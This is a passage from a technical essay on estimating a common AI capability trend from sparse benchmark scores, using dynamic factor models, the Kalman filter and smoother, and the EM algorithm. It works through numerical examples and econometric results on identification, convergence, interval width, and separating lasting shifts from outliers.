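Barigozzi and Luciani allow some series to have their own random walk, drifting intercept or changing slope, but assume that the share of such series falls towards zero as the panel grows. For example, the share would fall from 10% to 1% if there were 10 such series in a panel of 100 and 100 in a panel of 10,000. Because the assumption only concerns what happens as the panel grows, it does not limit how many such series a panel of 59 benchmarks can have.

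Benchmarks can drift apart permanently for several reasons. Once a benchmark's questions leak, the leak can't be undone. Developers may train for a popular benchmark more with every release, and testers improve the scaffolds for some benchmarks and neglect others. AI models also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern on both. If one developer's share of the panel grows, these differences cause lasting movements in individual benchmarks.

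The size of the problem depends on how many benchmarks are informative at the same time. Suppose each has an independent random walk with monthly shocks of 1 percentage point. After two years, a typical benchmark is about 4.9 points away from the common trend. The average over 20 benchmarks is off by 1.1 points, and the average over five by 2.2. If a new benchmark's constant is estimated against those five, it includes their error, which remains after the old benchmarks stop being informative.

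Economic series have the same problem, and Barigozzi and Luciani consider individual random walks the relevant case for large macroeconomic datasets. They treat each one as another hidden quantity. They argue informally that the common factors can still be recovered from a large panel even when many series have their own random walk. The assumption that the share of such series vanishes matters for recovering the individual random walks themselves. This is fairly good news for AI, since the common trend is the main target, but the argument needs far more benchmarks than testers run in any one month.

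*Estimating cross-section common stochastic trends in nonstationary panel data* (Bai, 2004) applies principal components to the levels of the series. Barigozzi and Luciani point out that this is valid only if every idiosyncratic component is stationary. The variance of a random walk grows without limit, so a random walk in a single series can dominate the levels and look like a common trend.

*A PANIC Attack on Unit Roots and Cointegration* (Bai and Ng, 2004) uses changes in the data to test the common and idiosyncratic parts separately. Taking changes turns an individual random walk into a series of separate shocks. But it treats every idiosyncratic component as if it might be a random walk, which makes the factor estimates less precise when most of those components are stationary. It also requires removing steady growth before extracting the components. With benchmarks, that would remove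 the average rate of progress, which the analyst would have to add back afterwards.

Barigozzi and Luciani keep the data in levels and include an individual random walk only for the series that have one. This is more precise but requires knowing in advance which series those are, and they suggest using Bai and Ng's test to find out. Such a test needs long series, and few benchmarks have even two years of informative scores, so an analyst would have to use judgement. A reasonable choice is to give a random walk to benchmarks with known leaks or frequent changes of scaffold, and then check how much the common trend changes when other benchmarks get one too.

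Giving every benchmark its own random walk would be the cautious choice, but it would add 59 hidden quantities to a model that otherwise has three: the trend, the slope and the transitory component. Idiosyncratic components that fade slowly would add just as many. Doz and Fuleky (2019), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, describe how to avoid these extra quantities by subtracting a fraction of the previous month's value from each observation. This method suits complete economic series better than benchmarks, which often have no score from the month before.

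### What else the equations assume

The score equation is linear, so a benchmark with a constant of 40 and a loading of 8 has an expected score of 112% when the factor reaches 9. A straight line may be a tolerable approximation near the middle of a benchmark's range, but scores on every successful benchmark eventually leave the middle.

The loadings are constant, so in the model a one-point increase in capability adds as much to a benchmark's score in 2026 as in 2023. In practice, a new scaffold or a new set of questions can easily change how much it adds.

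The shocks follow a normal distribution. Barigozzi and Luciani call this assumption reasonable in macroeconomics but not strictly necessary. It is less reasonable for AI, where a new training method can raise many scores at once. Under a normal distribution, shocks larger than five standard deviations occur in fewer than one month in a million. When one does occur, the model tends either to spread the jump over the neighbouring months or to estimate a larger shock variance, which makes the trend follow noise more closely in other months.

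Finally, the errors on different benchmarks should be at most weakly correlated. Doz and Fuleky distinguish two versions of this assumption. In the exact factor model, which goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on human cognitive ability, the errors, or idiosyncratic components, are uncorrelated. The approximate factor model permits mild correlation but relies on a very large number of series to average it out.

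Neither version fits a benchmark panel well. When a single AI model supplies most of a month's scores, its peculiarities affect all of them. If the errors on 20 benchmarks have a standard deviation of 3 points and are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.7. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average is 1.7, and adding more benchmarks could never bring it below 1.6. Much of this shared error arises because the AI model tested may be better or worse than the trend, and an equation can represent that difference directly.

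### A gap for each AI model

In a version of the model better suited to AI data, scores belong to AI models instead of months:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Score of AI model *m* on benchmark *i* | *y*ᵢₘ = *a*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ *θ*ₘ + *ξ*ᵢₘ |
| Ability of AI model *m* | *θ*ₘ = *τ*(*r*ₘ) − *d*ₘ |

Here *r*ₘ is the month of release, *τ*(*r*ₘ) is the frontier trend in that month and *d*ₘ is the AI model's gap to the frontier, which is zero or positive. The trend and slope follow the same equations as before. Suppose the trend is at 150 and a developer releases a small AI model with a gap of 12. On a benchmark with a constant of −40 and a loading of 0.8, its expected score is 70.4%, compared with 80% for a frontier model. This single gap also lowers its expected scores on all other benchmarks, in proportion to their loadings. The small AI models that Alibaba released in September 2024 would then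 have large gaps instead of pulling the trend down.

This version needs no monthly averages or running maximum, and it can use the scores of AI models behind the frontier. These scores help estimate the benchmarks' constants and loadings, even where they provide little information about the frontier.

The closest existing work is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which models each AI model's ability as the sum of a trend at its release date and a random deviation. The deviations can be positive or negative, so the trend describes the average AI model in the data, not the frontier. When the analysis included AI models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its smooth trends had difficulty fitting a kink in the data. If the trend's slope changes through monthly shocks, the trend can bend at such a point without the analyst choosing the date.

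Measuring gaps from the frontier raises another identification problem. Adding 5 to the trend and 5 to every gap leaves all abilities unchanged, so the height of the frontier depends on what the analyst assumes about the gaps. Analysts commonly assume that small gaps are the most likely and larger ones progressively rarer, which keeps the trend close to the best AI models. If developers later release a larger share of small AI models, the typical gap grows and the assumption becomes wrong. Estimating separate gap distributions for flagship and small models reduces this problem.

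The spread of the gaps also determines how much the dynamic equations matter. If the spread is close to zero, all AI models released in the same month are about equally capable, and each score is strong evidence about the trend. If it is very large, the trend has almost no influence on the individual abilities, and the factor model becomes practically static, like that of Ho and colleagues except that it relates ability to score by a straight line.

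Treating the gaps as independent is a simplification, because a developer that trails the frontier by a year will probably still trail it with its next release. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* links releases within a family to account for this, and an analyst could do something similar here by giving each developer its own lasting gap.

The transitory component is harder to keep because, in a month with one release, a temporary dip in the common factor has exactly the same effect on the scores as a gap in that AI model. The two can be distinguished only in months with several releases, so it is simpler to drop the transitory component and let the gaps account for temporary dips. However, gaps that are never negative cannot follow a normal distribution, so the standard Kalman filter is no longer exact.

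## How the Kalman smoother and the EM algorithm find the trend

The unknowns in the equations are the path of the common trend and the fixed parameters, which are the benchmarks' constants, loadings and error variances, and the variances of the shocks. The Kalman filter and smoother could compute the trend if the parameters were known, and simple regressions would give the parameters if the trend were known. The EM algorithm alternates between these two calculations until the results stop changing.

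The filter and smoother are easiest to follow in a small example with known parameters. The example uses quarters instead of months and leaves out the transitory component and the slope shocks, so the trend is a random walk with constant drift.

### Predicting and updating

For each quarter, the filter produces an estimate of the trend and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. It works through the quarters in order, in two steps:

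| Step | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | *m*ₜ⁻ = *m*ₜ₋₁ + *g* | *P*ₜ⁻ = *P*ₜ₋₁ + *Q* |
| Update | *m*ₜ = *P*ₜ (*m*ₜ⁻/*P*ₜ⁻ + Σ *z*ᵢₜ/*R*ᵢ) | 1/*P*ₜ = 1/*P*ₜ⁻ + Σ 1/*R*ᵢ |

*g* is the drift and *Q* is the variance of the trend shock. The minus sign marks a prediction made without the quarter's scores. A reading *z*ᵢₜ is a score converted to the trend's scale by subtracting the benchmark's constant and dividing by its loading. *R*ᵢ is the error variance on that scale. The sums include only the benchmarks that have a score in the quarter.

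Suppose the estimate for the first quarter is 150 with a variance of 5, the drift is 3 per quarter and the shock variance is 4. The prediction for the second quarter is then 153 with a variance of 9. Two benchmarks have scores in that quarter:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −60 | −50 |
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score | 66.4% | 12% |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
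| Reading on the trend's scale | 158 | 155 |
| Error variance on the trend's scale | 9 | 36 |

The errors are equally large in percentage points, but benchmark B has half the loading. Each point of error in its score therefore shifts the trend value implied by that score twice as far, which makes its error variance four times as high on the trend's scale.

Adding the reciprocals of the three variances gives 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 1/4, so the updated variance is 4. The prediction and benchmark A each get a weight of 4/9 because they are equally precise, and benchmark B gets 1/9. With these weights, the updated estimate is 155.44.

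The update can also be calculated from the difference between each score and its expected value. Given a trend of 153, the expected scores were 62.4% on benchmark A and 11.2% on benchmark B. The score on A was 4 points higher than expected, which raises the estimate by 2.22, and the score on B was 0.8 points higher, which raises it by 0.22.

Weighting by precision makes a large difference when benchmarks vary in quality. *Mean Square Errors of factors extracted using principal components, linear projections* (Barigozzi, Fresoli and Ruiz, 2026) compares several ways of estimating a single factor. In one design, the factor had a variance of 1 and the 50 series had very unequal error variances. Treating all series as equally noisy gave the estimated factor an error variance of 0.26. Allowing each series its own error variance reduced this to 0.16.

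### Quarters without scores, and the starting point

If no scores arrive in the third quarter, the sums in the update step are empty, so the estimate is the prediction, 158.44, with a variance of 8. If only benchmark B had a score, the variance would be 6.5. The method works without filling in the missing scores, and having less data makes the estimate more uncertain. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) combines annual and monthly data in the same way. It treats the annual values as missing within the year and updates with only the monthly ones.

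If both benchmarks had scores in every quarter, the variance after each update would settle at 3.7. When the panel has irregular gaps, the variance never settles, because each quarter without scores adds another 4. An accurate chart of the AI trend would therefore have an uncertainty band that widens between releases and narrows when a well-tested AI model comes out.

The filter also needs a starting estimate for the period before the first scores. A stationary quantity has a long-run mean and variance that can be used for this, but a random walk has neither. The usual solution is to start with a rough guess and give it a very large variance. Suppose the guess is 100 with a variance of 10,000, and the first quarter's scores amount to a reading of 150 with a variance of 5. The updated estimate is 149.98, so a guess that was wrong by 50 units has almost no influence. If the guess had a variance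 of 10, the updated estimate would be 133.3, which is far too low, and its variance of only 3.3 would understate the error.

Barigozzi and Luciani choose the starting variance by treating the factors as just short of non-stationary, with a coefficient of 0.99, and computing the long-run variance this implies. For a single factor, the result is about 50 times the shock variance. In their simulations, which used panels without gaps, the filter's uncertainty stopped changing noticeably within five periods, even with only five series.

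### The backward pass and revisions

The filter's estimate for the first quarter ignores the second quarter's scores, although they are informative about it. If the trend was higher than predicted in the second quarter, it was probably already higher than estimated in the first. The smoother adds this information by going through the quarters again from last to first:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
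| Share carried back | *C*ₜ = *P*ₜ / *P*ₜ₊₁⁻ |
| Smoothed estimate | *m*ₜˢ = *m*ₜ + *C*ₜ (*m*ₜ₊₁ˢ − *m*ₜ₊₁⁻) |
| Smoothed variance | *P*ₜˢ = *P*ₜ + *C*ₜ² (*P*ₜ₊₁ˢ − *P*ₜ₊₁⁻) |

This version is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which *Data-Driven Dynamic Factor Modeling via Manifold Learning* (2025) also uses after its filter. In the example, the second quarter's prediction had a variance of 9, with 5 from uncertainty about the first quarter and 4 from the new shock. The smoother therefore changes the first quarter's estimate by 5/9 of the change in the second quarter's estimate. The second quarter's estimate rose by 2.44 when the scores arrived, so the first quarter's rises by 1.36, to 151.36, and its variance falls from 5 to 3.46.

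Because the third quarter has no reading, its estimate equals its prediction, so the estimates for the earlier quarters do not change. Now suppose the fourth quarter has a reading of 167 with an error variance of 6. The table gives the estimates before and after this reading, with variances in brackets.

| Quarter | Before the new reading | After the new reading | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151.36 (3.46) | 152.04 (3.18) | +0.69 |
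| 2 | 155.44 (4.00) | 156.68 (3.11) | +1.23 |
| 3 | 158.44 (8.00) | 160.91 (4.44) | +2.47 |
| 4 | 161.44 (12.00) | 165.15 (4.00) | +3.70 |

The revision shrinks with every step back, because each quarter receives only a share of the next one's revision. Recent estimates therefore change most when new scores arrive, and estimates from several years ago hardly change. If the high reading came from a sudden jump in the fourth quarter, the smoother has wrongly moved part of that jump into the earlier quarters.

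For the latest quarter, the smoothed estimate is the same as the filtered one, since there are no later scores to add. This estimate is the most likely to change as new scores arrive, which makes it hard to tell whether AI progress has just sped up. An analyst who tests the method on past data should compare the filtered estimates with what people knew at the time, because the smoothed estimates also use later scores.

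In AI panels, late tests of older models also cause revisions, because the panel dates each score by the model's release and so adds the new score to a past month. The third quarter in the example might get its first score a year later. Banbura and Modugno, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets with arbitrary pattern*, derive how the unexpected part of a data release changes a forecast. The same calculation would show which benchmarks caused a revision of the AI trend. In the second quarter of the example, benchmark A accounts for 2.22 of the 2.44 points.

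### Estimating the parameters with EM

The filter and smoother need the parameters, which nobody knows in advance. Barigozzi and Luciani estimate them as follows:

1. Compute the change in each series from one period to the next, and extract the principal components of these changes. They give starting values for the loadings.
2. Apply these loadings to the levels of the series to get a rough path for the factors. Estimate the factors' dynamics from this path and the error variances from the residual changes.
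3. Run the Kalman smoother with these parameters.
4. Re-estimate the loadings, variances and dynamics from the smoothed factors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results hardly change.

Estimating the starting values from changes in the series prevents random walks in individual series from being mistaken for common factors. Each change contains two measurement errors, so for series without a random walk of their own, Barigozzi and Luciani halve the variance of the residual changes to get the starting error variance.

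Barigozzi and Luciani (2020), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, point out that estimating the factors and loadings simultaneously is infeasible in a large panel. The algorithm instead alternates between the two. When the factors are held fixed, each series needs only its own small regression. The algorithm converges in a few rounds if the starting values are good.

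Step 4 differs from an ordinary regression because the smoothed trend is itself uncertain. Suppose a benchmark has scores in three quarters. The smoothed trend in those quarters was 5 units below its average, at its average and 5 units above it, with a variance of 4 each time. The scores were 4 points below their average, at their average and 4 points above it. An ordinary regression multiplies each quarter's trend deviation by its score deviation and divides the sum of these products, 40, by the sum of the squared trend deviations, 50. The resulting loading of 0.8 fits the scores perfectly, so the estimated error variance is zero. In the next round, the filter would treat this benchmark's scores as exact and ignore all other benchmarks in the quarters where it has a score.

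EM adds the three variances to the squared trend estimates, because the expected square of the true trend is the square of its estimate plus its variance. The loading is then 40/62, or 0.65, and the error variance is 2.1. Adding the variances makes the trend less likely to copy one benchmark.

Maximum likelihood can still produce such a result when there are few series. For example, statsmodels' *Dynamic factors and coincident indices*, a tutorial for a Python statistics library, fits one factor to monthly changes in four US series over 431 months. With the data scaled to a variance of 1, the estimated variance of the error shocks in industrial production is about one millionth, so this series almost completely determines the factor. The software warns that the standard errors may be unstable. A benchmark panel has more series but far fewer scores for each, so the problem is at least as likely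 there. A simple safeguard is to set a minimum error variance for each benchmark, for example from the variation between repeated runs of the same AI model.

The filter also measures how well a set of parameters fits the scores. For benchmark A, it predicted a score of 62.4% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which combines uncertainty about the trend with measurement error. The actual score of 66.4% was a moderate surprise. The likelihood combines the surprises from all scores, and a round of EM never lowers it. However, EM can stop at a set of parameters that fits better than all similar sets but worse than some very different one. The tutorial, which maximises the likelihood directly, reduces the same risk by starting one optimisation method from the result of another.

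### Starting values for a benchmark panel

The recommended starting values are hard to compute for AI benchmarks, because few benchmarks have scores in consecutive months. Instead of taking changes, *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* forecasts each series from its own past and extracts principal components from the forecast errors, so the researcher does not have to decide for each series whether to take changes. In its simulations, forecasting one period ahead worked quite well even in fairly short samples. But this method also needs a past value for every current one.

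The ECI is a more practical starting point. Regressing each benchmark's scores on the ECI values of the tested AI models gives a first constant and loading, even if the scores are years apart. EM can then improve these values. Because the ECI is a static estimate, an analyst should also try other starting points to check that the final trend does not merely reproduce the ECI.

The starting values for the shock variances are especially important. If the starting variance of the trend shocks is tiny, the smoother produces a nearly straight trend. The estimated shocks in that trend are also tiny, so the next round of EM barely changes the variance. The algorithm can take a very long time to move away from this starting value, or appear to have converged when it has not.

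Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, estimated the euro area's long-run output from 118 series over 95 quarters. An earlier US version of their model identified the trend from cointegrating relations, which required more than 50 years of quarterly data. For the shorter euro area sample, they modelled the common trend as a random walk. An unconstrained random walk follows output too closely and makes the estimated long-run level fluctuate too much, so they set a low starting value for the variance of the trend's changes. At that value, the trend would typically move by only about 1% in 100 years, apart from the separate long-run growth of each series.

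A benchmark panel is even shorter, so its data alone probably cannot determine the shock variances either. But the euro area's tight value would be a poor choice for AI, because it would favour a smooth trend from the outset when large lasting shocks are plausible. It is better to start from several values, from nearly straight to very flexible trends, and compare both the likelihoods and the resulting histories. If two very different histories fit about equally well, the panel does not contain enough information to choose between them.

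### Consistency and its conditions

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Barigozzi and Luciani prove that their estimates of the loadings and factors are consistent, with a rate of min(√*n*, √*T*), where *n* is the number of series and *T* the number of periods. If both quadruple, the typical error halves. If only one grows, the other eventually limits the accuracy.

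If the loadings are known, the error in the estimated factors shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, because independent errors in a period's scores average out. The error in the loadings, given known factors, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, because each period adds an observation to the regression. This error can shrink faster, in proportion to 1/*T*, when a factor follows a random walk, because the factor tends to move further from its starting point over time and so adds more variation to the regression.

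The proof requires that no series has its own random walk, drifting intercept or changing slope. The factors must affect the whole panel, and the errors on different series can only be mildly correlated. The proof also assumes that every series has a value in every period.

These conditions limit what the theorem implies for data on 59 benchmarks over 44 months. If 14% of the cells hold a score, an average month has about eight scores for averaging out errors, and an average benchmark has about six for estimating its loadings. Adding a benchmark that nobody ran in a given month does not directly improve that month's estimate.

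The number of parameters is another problem. With one factor, 59 benchmarks have 59 constants, 59 loadings and 59 error variances, or 177 parameters. About 360 scores are roughly two per parameter, and no rate of convergence can make up for that. An analyst needs to reduce the effective number of parameters, for example by assuming that loadings and error variances are similar across benchmarks of the same type unless the scores clearly indicate otherwise.

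### Simulated panels

Barigozzi and Luciani also tested their method on artificial data, where they knew the true factors. Their panels had 75 to 300 series and 75 to 300 periods, and they generated each type 1,000 times. The common component accounted for only a third of the variance of the changes. The errors in the data were correlated over time and between series, but Barigozzi and Luciani deliberately estimated a model that treated them as uncorrelated.

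The main results compare the new method with three estimators that use principal components. Like Bai and Ng's method, the closest competitor works with changes, but it treats steady growth more carefully. The table gives the new method's mean squared error divided by this competitor's, for panels with two factors that affect the series without delay. Values below 1 mean that the new method has the smaller error. In each panel, the number of series with a linear trend equalled the number with their own random walk.

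| Series and periods | No own random walks | 25 series | 50 series | 75 series | 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 each | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.55 | – | – |
| 100 each | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.45 | 1.44 | – |
| 200 each | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.87 |
| 300 each | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.08 |

The new method works much better when few series have their own random walk. In the smallest panels, its error is less than half the competitor's when a third of the series have one, but 55% larger than the competitor's when two thirds do. Barigozzi and Luciani attribute the decline to the extra hidden quantities the smoother has to estimate. This is another reason not to give every benchmark its own random walk as a precaution, especially since the simulation supplied the method with the correct list of series that needed one.

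A convergence rate is a poor guide to accuracy in a panel of limited size. In theory, principal components of the levels converge at nearly the same rate as the new method, but in these designs the new method's error was 40% to 58% as large, even without individual random walks. With individual random walks, principal components of the levels failed almost completely.

Barigozzi and Luciani repeated the comparison with shocks from a Student *t* distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution. The ratios were similar or somewhat lower. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where large shocks are likely, but the ratios only compare the two methods, and both could become less accurate when extreme shocks occur.

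In a separate calculation with all parameters known, the filter's error variance for the factors was 71% lower with ten series than with five, and 94% lower with 50 than with five. The smoother, which also goes backwards through the data, had an error variance 32% to 53% below the filter's, and that reduction had no clear relation to the number of series. An average month in the benchmark panel has about eight scores, so a few more scores per month and the use of later data should both help considerably.

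But even the smallest simulated panel had 5,625 observations, more than 15 times as many as the 360 scores in the benchmark panel. It also had about 25 observations for each loading and error variance. No design included missing values, although the ability to handle them is the main reason to use this method for AI. The competing method that did better in some designs needs changes between consecutive periods, so those results are of little use for a sparse panel. The simulations support the general approach, but they do not show how accurate it would be with benchmark data. Testing that would require simulated panels with the same gaps as the real one.

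### Why the intervals are too narrow

The variances from the filter and smoother assume that the model is correct and the parameters are known exactly. *Heterogeneous economic growth vulnerability across Euro Area countries under stressed scenarios* (2025) makes this point about the smoother's error estimates and adds the uncertainty about the parameters by subsampling, which repeats the estimation on parts of the data. Barigozzi, Fresoli and Ruiz conclude that this uncertainty is negligible if √*N*/*T* approaches zero as the panel grows, where *N* is the number of series. The ratio is 0.17 for 59 complete series and 44 months, but the comparable figure is 0.47 with eight scores per month and six per benchmark, so relying on this result would be unwise.

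In the example, even if someone had observed the trend without error for 15 quarters and estimated the drift by averaging the 14 changes, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.53 per quarter, because each change contains a shock with a variance of 4. Suppose an analyst forecasts the trend one year ahead from the third quarter's estimate, before the fourth quarter's reading arrives. If the drift is known, the forecast has a variance of 24 and a 90% interval of ±8.1. Including the uncertainty about the drift raises the variance to 32.5 and widens the interval to ±9.4. Real scores contain measurement errors, so the uncertainty about the drift would be larger.

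Errors in a benchmark's constant are harder to notice. If the constant of benchmark A is 1.6 points too low, each of its readings is 2 units too high. Averaging over more quarters does not remove this error, because it is the same every time. If testers later stop using benchmark A, the estimated trend may drop slightly for that reason alone. The smoother's variances do not account for errors in the constant.

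Ignoring correlation between errors can also make the intervals too narrow. In one simulation, Barigozzi, Fresoli and Ruiz used 50 series with correlated errors and a factor that kept 70% of its value from one period to the next, then ran the filter as if the errors were uncorrelated. The error variances they calculated for this filter were 5% to 9% below the average squared errors in the simulated data, which would make the intervals only slightly too narrow. But each series' errors were strongly correlated with those of only a few other series. In AI data, a single AI model can affect all of a month's scores, so the intervals would be much too narrow unless the equations include a gap for each AI model.

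In the same simulations, with 50 series and moderate noise, using past values as well as current ones reduced the filter's error variance by about a tenth, from 0.173 to 0.155. The reduction was much larger when the factor was close to non-stationary, as the AI trend is. Uncertainty about the drift and the shock variances therefore matters more here than in most stationary models.

A bootstrap can account for uncertainty in the parameters. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many panels with the same gaps as the real one, runs the full EM algorithm on each, and measures how far the estimated trends are from the simulated ones. Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani also obtain their uncertainty bands from a bootstrap. Alternatively, Bayesian estimation produces a range of plausible parameters along with the trend. It suits a sparse panel well because it can incorporate the assumption that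 similar benchmarks have similar loadings, but with only six scores per benchmark, the width of the intervals will depend noticeably on that assumption.

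## Telling a lasting change from a short-run jump

When scores on many benchmarks rise together in one month, a factor model has to divide the rise among the common trend, the transitory component and noise. Only the part assigned to the trend still affects forecasts several years ahead.

### Four kinds of event

A lasting level shift raises capability once and leaves the later pace of progress unchanged. A new training method would have this effect if it improved AI models on many kinds of task and all later models used it. A slope change alters the pace, for example because developers start to expand their computing budgets faster. It is hard to notice at first because its effect builds up slowly.

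A transitory common movement affects many benchmarks and fades over several months. This would happen if the companies hosting new AI models had software bugs and fixed them gradually. A one-period outlier affects only a single month's scores. Suppose a tester's software cuts off long answers, and the tester fixes it only after running one month's releases on every benchmark. That month's scores are all too low, and the next month's are normal. If only one benchmark jumps, say because its questions leaked, the movement belongs to that benchmark's idiosyncratic component.

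A fall in the common factor is harder to interpret, since AI models do not normally become less capable after their release. Some falls come from the choice of AI models, as in September 2024, when Alibaba's small models pulled the monthly average down. Others are falls only relative to a rising trend. Suppose the trend rises by 1 point a month, and developers hold back their releases for four months and then release AI models that are 5 points better. In the fourth month, the frontier is 4 points below the trend, although no score has dropped. In the fifth month, it is back on the trend.

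A developer may also release an AI model that is 6 points ahead of the trend, after which the frontier doesn't advance for six months while the trend catches up. GPT-4's year at the top of the ECI may have been a temporary lead of this kind, or a level shift followed by slow growth. There were hardly any frontier releases that year, so there is little evidence for either explanation.

### A step and an outlier in the smoother

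The simplest model that shows the problem has one reading a month, a trend that follows a random walk without drift, and independent noise. If the trend shocks have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 2, the variance of the filter's prediction settles at 2. This equals the noise variance, so the filter moves halfway from its prediction to each new reading.

In the middle of a long sample, the smoother gives an observation *j* months away a weight of (1/3)(1/2)^|*j*|, so the month's own reading gets a third of the weight, each neighbouring month a sixth, and each month two away a twelfth. The table shows the estimates for a lasting step of 6 points and for a one-month outlier of 6 points. Readings unaffected by the step or outlier are exactly at the old level.

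| Months from the event | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step:** reading | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Filter | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Smoother | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| **Outlier:** reading | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Smoother | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The smoothed trend starts to rise before the step and has completed a third of its rise by the month before. On a chart, this would be easy to mistake for a slope increase lasting a few months. The filtered trend does not rise early, but it takes about three months to get close to the new level.

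In the month of the event, the filter gives 3 in both cases, because the readings up to that point are identical.

Adding benchmarks sharpens the estimate of the step but does not necessarily keep the outlier out of the trend. If 20 equally good benchmarks have independent noise, the noise variance of their average is a twentieth of a single benchmark's, and the filter moves 92% of the way to each new reading. The smoothed trend then shows a nearly sharp step, from 0.5 in the month before it to 5.5 in the month it occurs. But an outlier that affects all 20 benchmarks does not average out. If the model has no transitory component and no common noise, the smoother puts 5.1 of the outlier's 6 points into the trend for that month.

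### The assumed variances

The division also depends on the ratio of the trend-shock variance to the noise variance. The next table shows the same example with a stiffer trend and a more flexible one.

| Variance ratio | Step: month before | Step: month of event | Outlier: month of event | Outlier: month on either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
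| 3.2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

A stiff trend is nearly unaffected by the outlier, but it turns the step into a long ramp. A flexible trend follows the step well, but it also absorbs two thirds of the outlier as if it were real progress. With normally distributed shocks, no ratio works well for both events.

The analyst can estimate the ratio from the data, but maximum likelihood often puts the variance of a slowly changing quantity at exactly zero even when the true variance is positive, as Stock and Watson (1998) showed in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*. This can happen in the random walk with noise, where the trend-shock variance equals the variance of the monthly changes plus twice the covariance between successive changes. In the example these are 5 and −2, which gives 1. If the covariance in a short sample is −2.6 instead, the sum is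 −0.2. A variance cannot be negative, so the best-fitting value is zero.

Stock and Watson's correction starts from a statistic that tests whether trend growth is constant. They then find the variance at which the observed value of that statistic would be the median, so that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. They applied this to postwar growth in US output per person. Maximum likelihood implied that trend growth had not changed, whereas the upper range of their corrected estimates implied that annual trend growth had fallen by 0.9 percentage points since the 1950s.

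For AI, this defect matters most for the slope. The monthly slope shocks are probably small, and there are only 44 months of data. A fitted slope variance of zero would make the estimated rate of progress constant, and a reader could easily mistake that for evidence against an acceleration.

The correction can also make the estimated variance too large. Holston, Laubach and Williams (2017) used Stock and Watson's correction in a well-known model of the natural rate of interest, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, but their version differed from the original. According to Buncic (2021), this difference spuriously inflated the estimated variance and exaggerated the decline in the natural rate.

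### The assumed correlation

So far we have treated the trend shocks and the noise as uncorrelated. This assumption is built into most models, but it may be false. A new training method could raise capability permanently while the first scores understate the gain, because testers have not yet adapted their scaffolds to it. The trend shock would then be positive and the noise negative. The correlation would instead be positive if developers presented their breakthroughs using unusually large computing budgets that they did not repeat for later AI models.

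In the random walk with noise, the readings do not determine the correlation between the two shocks. The model has three unknowns, the variances of the two shocks and the covariance between them, but the readings supply only two numbers, the variance of the changes and the covariance of successive changes. Each row of the next table shows the smoothed trend around the same 6-point step. All three rows imply the same two numbers, 5 and −2, and have a trend-shock variance of 1.

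| Correlation | Noise variance | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The trend finishes rising a month before the readings move if the correlation is −1, but does not start rising until they move if it is +1. The three models fit any series equally well, so more data would not help to choose between them.

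Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2003), in *Why Are the Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Components Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, used a result that explains why the filtered estimates are the same in all three cases. If the trend is a random walk and the other component is stationary, the current trend is the long-range forecast, adjusted for average growth. That forecast depends on the observable behaviour of the series, not on how the shocks are correlated.

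The puzzle was that two standard methods gave opposite pictures of the US economy. One, the unobserved-components model, assumed uncorrelated shocks and found a smooth trend with large, long cycles. The other, the Beveridge–Nelson decomposition, computed the trend from long-range forecasts and found a volatile trend with small, short cycles. In a 2001 draft of the article, Morley and colleagues fitted both to quarterly output from 1947 to 1998:

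| | Uncorrelated shocks | Correlation left free |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the trend shock | 0.69% | 1.24% |
| Length of the cycle | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Log-likelihood | −286.6 | −284.7 |

The methods disagreed only because of the assumption of zero correlation. When Morley and colleagues dropped it, the two decompositions were identical and the estimated correlation was −0.9. Half a century of quarterly data rejected a correlation of zero, but rather narrowly, since the difference in log-likelihood is only about 2. Yet the two correlations imply very different histories of the economy.

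They could estimate the correlation only because they let the cycle depend on its values in the previous two quarters, which gave them the third number they needed. The benchmark model's transitory component depends only on the previous month, so the correlation isn't identified. Adding a second month would identify it in theory, but 44 months of patchy data would hardly determine the estimate. Oh and Zivot (2006), in *The Clark Model with Correlated Components*, extended the analysis to trends whose slope also changes, and they also needed further restrictions to identify the parameters.

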